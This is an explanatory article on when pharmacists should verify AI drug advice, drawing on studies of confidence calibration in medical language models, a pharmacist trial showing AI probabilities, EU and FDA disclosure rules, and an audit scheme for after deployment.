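Suppose that of every 1,000 answers in a group, 970 are right, 29 contain an error that costs 100, and one contains an error that costs 10,000. Skipping the check then costs an average of 2.9 + 10 = 12.9 per answer, more than the 6 that a check costs. A department that priced all 30 errors at 100 would calculate an average of only 3 and skip the check.

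The 200 scored answers are too few to estimate a rate of one in 1,000, so it is safer to keep a list of drugs and patients, such as blood thinners, chemotherapy and newborns, for which pharmacists always check the answer. A low confidence score can prompt a second check in these cases, but pharmacists still do the first check when the score is high.

Average calibration is a poor guide to this danger. *BAS*, a paper from an October 2026 conference on language models, weighs answering against abstaining in a similar way. Its scoring method combines results across many risk thresholds and penalizes confident errors heavily. Models with similar expected calibration error (ECE) got very different scores because some made highly overconfident mistakes more often.

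### Which signal ranks medical answers best

The rule needs a value for *p*, and medical studies have compared ways of getting one. *Large Language Model Uncertainty Measurement and Calibration for Medical Diagnosis and Treatment* (Savage, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested verbal confidence, token probability and agreement between samples. The 723 cases came from licensing exams, published hospital case reports and a set that two of the researchers wrote. The models answered in their own words. Two doctors graded each answer, and a third settled disagreements.

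For verbal confidence, each model rated its answer from 0 to 100 in a second request. For agreement, it answered the same question 15 times. Agreement usually ranked answers best:

| Model | Best AUROC from agreement, diagnosis | Best AUROC from agreement, treatment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.68 | 0.75 |

The exceptions were Llama 3 on diagnosis, where verbal confidence did better, and Llama 2 on treatment, where token probability did better. Most scores were worse at ranking treatment answers than diagnoses, perhaps because several treatments can be partly right. That is discouraging for pharmacists, whose questions are mostly about treatment.

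The method of measuring agreement also mattered. Software that turned each answer into a list of numbers and compared the lists gave the best ranking, but nearly all its scores fell between 0.8 and 1, so they would need correcting with scored cases. Counting how many of the 15 answers matched the most common one gave a slightly worse ranking, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.74, but its scores were better calibrated. Verbal confidence was almost always too high.

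Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, got a different result with multiple-choice questions. They gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam and compared each model's stated confidence with the probability of the letter it chose. For every model, the probability ranked answers better than stated confidence did. The table shows results for GPT-4o, the most accurate of the nine, at the best cut-off for each signal. The last two rows are calculated from the published rates.

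| GPT-4o | Verbal confidence | Probability of the letter |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Right above the cut-off | 95% | 98% |
| Right below the cut-off | 79% | 66% |
| Answers below the cut-off, for checking | 38% | 28% |
| Share of all errors among them | 74% | 87% |

Someone using the letter's probability would make about a quarter fewer checks and find more errors. The researchers chose the cut-offs on the same questions, which makes both signals look better than they are. The Brier scores hardly differed, at 0.10 and 0.09.

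Savage and colleagues, by contrast, had found that verbal confidence ranked answers better than token probability in GPT-4 and Llama 3. Answer format probably explains much of the disagreement, because Savage and colleagues took the average or minimum token probability over a free-text answer, while Bentegeac and colleagues used the probability of a single answer letter. The GPT-4o result is another reason to have the assistant choose from fixed recommendations, provided the supplier can still get the probabilities.

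#### Newer models

Stated confidence has become better calibrated on exam questions. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 medical specialties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.060 and GPT-5 had 0.063, compared with 0.094 for Gemini 2.5 and 0.127 for the older GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model, at 90.4%, but ranked fifth in calibration.

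Calibration also varied by specialty, with ECE averaged over the models ranging from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Chance may account for part of that range, since each specialty had only 100 questions. Even so, a hospital shouldn't assume one correction will fit every department.

Boie and colleagues also wrongly suggest that an ECE of 0.10 implies at least one confidently wrong answer in ten. A model that always says "90% sure" and is always right would have an ECE of 0.10. The study also doesn't report AUROC, so readers can't tell from it how well confidence would pick out answers to check.

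Agreement between samples can also overstate a model's accuracy. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found that o1, Gemini and DeepSeek models often gave consistent answers to clinical problems that they got wrong.

#### One threshold for different models

It would be unsafe for a hospital to accept every answer with a probability above 90% regardless of which model it buys, as Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) show in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*. In October 2026, they gave 1,273 questions from the US licensing exam to 13 decision models, which choose from a fixed list and return a probability for each option. AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.90. The table shows how four of the models did when they gave their answer a probability of at least 90%.

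| Model | Answers at 90% or more | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 877 | 15 | 1.7% |
| Luna Decisions | 979 | 26 | 2.7% |
| Kev 4B | 199 | 6 | 3.0% |
| Solar Decide Flash | 752 | 96 | 12.8% |

With a threshold of 94%, a pharmacist could accept this group of answers from the first three models but would have to check those from the fourth. Kev 4B had the lowest overall accuracy of the 13 models, at 68%, but its few high-probability answers were mostly right.

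A useful confidence score can make up for lower accuracy. JEV got 88.3% of the questions right. If each check costs 6 and each accepted wrong answer costs 100, checking JEV's 396 less confident answers and accepting the rest, 15 of which are wrong, would cost 396 × 6 + 15 × 100 = 3,876. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most accurate conventional model in the study, got only 40 questions wrong, but accepting all its answers would cost 40 × 100 = 4,000. Checking every answer would cost 7,638 with either model. The models may have seen these exam questions in training, so a hospital would have to repeat the calculation on its own cases.

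Overconfidence alone is not a reason to reject a model, because recalibration can correct it. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.81 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.33 for Microsoft-Decision-1.

### Clinicians who see the AI's confidence

A score that ranks answers well in a benchmark may still not help the person reading it. The closest experiment to the pharmacy example is the randomized trial in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025). Thirty US pharmacists compared photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images and accepted or rejected each bottle. Each pharmacist did 100 tasks alone and 100 with an AI whose advice was right 82 times. Half saw only the AI's verdict on the pills' features. The other half also saw a chart of the probabilities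 from 50 predictions.

| Correct decisions | No AI | AI alone | AI with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills, AI says reject | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pills, AI says accept | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pills, AI says accept | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pills, AI says reject | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All tasks | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

(The tasks without AI used different images, and the 81.2% and 94.6% cover all wrong and all right pills.)

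Lester and colleagues conclude, on very thin evidence, that showing the probabilities protected pharmacists from advice to accept the wrong pills. Only two tasks included such advice, so each group of 15 pharmacists made only 30 decisions on them. The two accuracy rates, 83.3% and 76.7%, represent 25 and 23 correct decisions.

For every 100 tasks, pharmacists who saw the probabilities let through about 1.2 wrong bottles instead of 2.3, and needlessly rejected about 5.7 right ones instead of 3.5. Their overall accuracy was lower, but the trade is a good one if a missed error does more harm than about two needless rejections.

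The trade-off could be worse in a real pharmacy. In the trial, 24% of bottles held the wrong pills, while Lester and colleagues cite a dispensing error rate of 1.5%. If pharmacists behaved the same way at the lower rate, showing the probabilities would prevent about 0.7 errors per 1,000 bottles and add about 29 needless rejections. Showing them would then be worthwhile only if a missed error did more than about 43 times as much harm as a needless rejection. That may well be the case, but a hospital has to use its own error rate to find out. The AI in the trial recognized images, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that states its confidence in drug advice.

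In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) studied how much the same 30 pharmacists trusted the AI. The pharmacists learned the right answer after every task, and an AI error lowered their trust by more than a correct recommendation raised it. Those who saw the probabilities trusted the AI more at the end. The reported P value for that difference, 0.04, matches a one-sided test, and the difference would not be significant at the usual 0.05 level in a two-sided test. Higher trust also doesn't mean that the pharmacists relied on the AI appropriately.

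In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells while seeing an AI's prediction and uncertainty score. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The score didn't prevent these errors, and because every expert saw it, the experiment can't show whether it made errors less frequent.

### What suppliers have to disclose

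In the European Union, Articles 13 to 15 of the AI Act set the relevant duties for AI systems classed as high-risk. Under Article 15, these systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and their instructions must state that level and how the provider measured it. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy and explain how people can oversee the system. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, and override its output.

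These duties don't apply yet because an amending law postponed them. That law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products. If the pharmacy assistant is high-risk because it counts as a medical device, the later date would apply.

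The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software for health professionals falls outside the legal definition of a device. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, is in use but isn't binding.

One of the four conditions for staying outside the definition is that professionals can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. To meet it, the FDA recommends that developers explain:

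- what the software is for and who should use it
- which information it needs about the patient
- how it works, what data it rests on and how it performed in clinical validation
- what is known and unknown about the particular patient, such as missing or unexpected data

Software for urgent decisions fails this condition because the professional has no time to do the review. The FDA's examples of software outside the definition include tools that flag drug interactions using approved labelling or peer-reviewed sources. A chatbot that composes drug advice without showing its sources would be less likely to fall outside the definition.

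Neither the three EU articles nor the FDA's recommendations require a confidence figure for each answer. Both deal mainly with how accurate the whole system was in testing, which is its behavioural reliability. A hospital that wants tested confidence scores, or accuracy on drug questions like its own, should therefore require this in its contract with the supplier.

### Monitoring after launch

The rule is valid only while the accuracy it is based on holds. Suppose the department sets *L* at 40 for minor interactions. The bar is then 1 − 6/40, or 85%, so pharmacists may accept "95% sure" answers to these questions unchecked. The department could monitor those answers as follows.

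1. Alongside the model version and prompt, store each answer's raw score and whether the pharmacist checked it. Keep the first score. Freyer and colleagues found that JEV chose the same option in all three runs on 98% of questions, but gave it exactly the same probability on only 45%. Someone who reran an answer scored at 84% might get 86% and skip the check.
2. Each quarter, draw 100 of the accepted "95% sure" answers at random and score them. If 90% are still right, about ten will be wrong.
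3. Suspend unchecked acceptance if 15 or more are wrong. This would happen by chance in about 7% of quarters if accuracy were still 90%, and in 92% of quarters if it had fallen to 80%.
4. Investigate every severe error at once, even if the average looks fine.
5. After any change to the model, the prompt or the sources it uses, go back to checking every answer until pharmacists have scored the new version.
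6. Once a year, measure again how many known errors the pharmacists' checks catch.

The audit has to include high-confidence answers because nobody else checks them, and even very high scores leave some mistakes. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models outside medicine, JEV made six errors in 819 Portuguese answers with a confidence of at least 97%. That error rate is low and consistent with the score, but the six errors would reach users if nobody checked answers above the threshold.

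### A user with no scored cases

A pharmacist in a small shop may use a general chatbot and have no department to score its answers, but can still decide when to check them by considering how much harm a mistake could do. If a mistake could seriously injure someone, the pharmacist should open the drug reference however confident the chatbot sounds, because its stated confidence is not strong enough evidence that the answer is right. For less serious questions, the pharmacist has good reason to check when the chatbot expresses low confidence, but shouldn't skip checking just because it expresses high confidence.

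The pharmacist can also ask the same question several times in separate conversations, so that the chatbot can't see its earlier answers. Savage and colleagues recommend counting matching answers when no scored cases are available, because the raw count was better calibrated than the alternatives. Asking 15 times, as they did, is impractical by hand, but three to five times would still reveal some unstable answers. The pharmacist should look the question up if the answers differ. Matching answers may still be wrong, because the chatbot can repeat the same mistake.

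Questioning the chatbot about its answer can help. German trainee doctors interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* said that chatbots could sound very certain and mention their limits only when challenged. A pharmacist could ask which facts about the patient would change the advice, then check those facts in the patient's record.

Every lookup can also add to a personal track record. The pharmacist should choose a kind of question in advance, check every answer to it and write down each result. If *n* answers in a row are right, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. To be reasonably sure that it is below *k*/*L*, the pharmacist needs

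$$n\ge\frac{3L}{k}$$

If *L* is 100 and *k* is 6, the pharmacist needs 50 right answers in a row, all from the same version of the chatbot. A single error means testing more cases, and an update to the chatbot means starting again.
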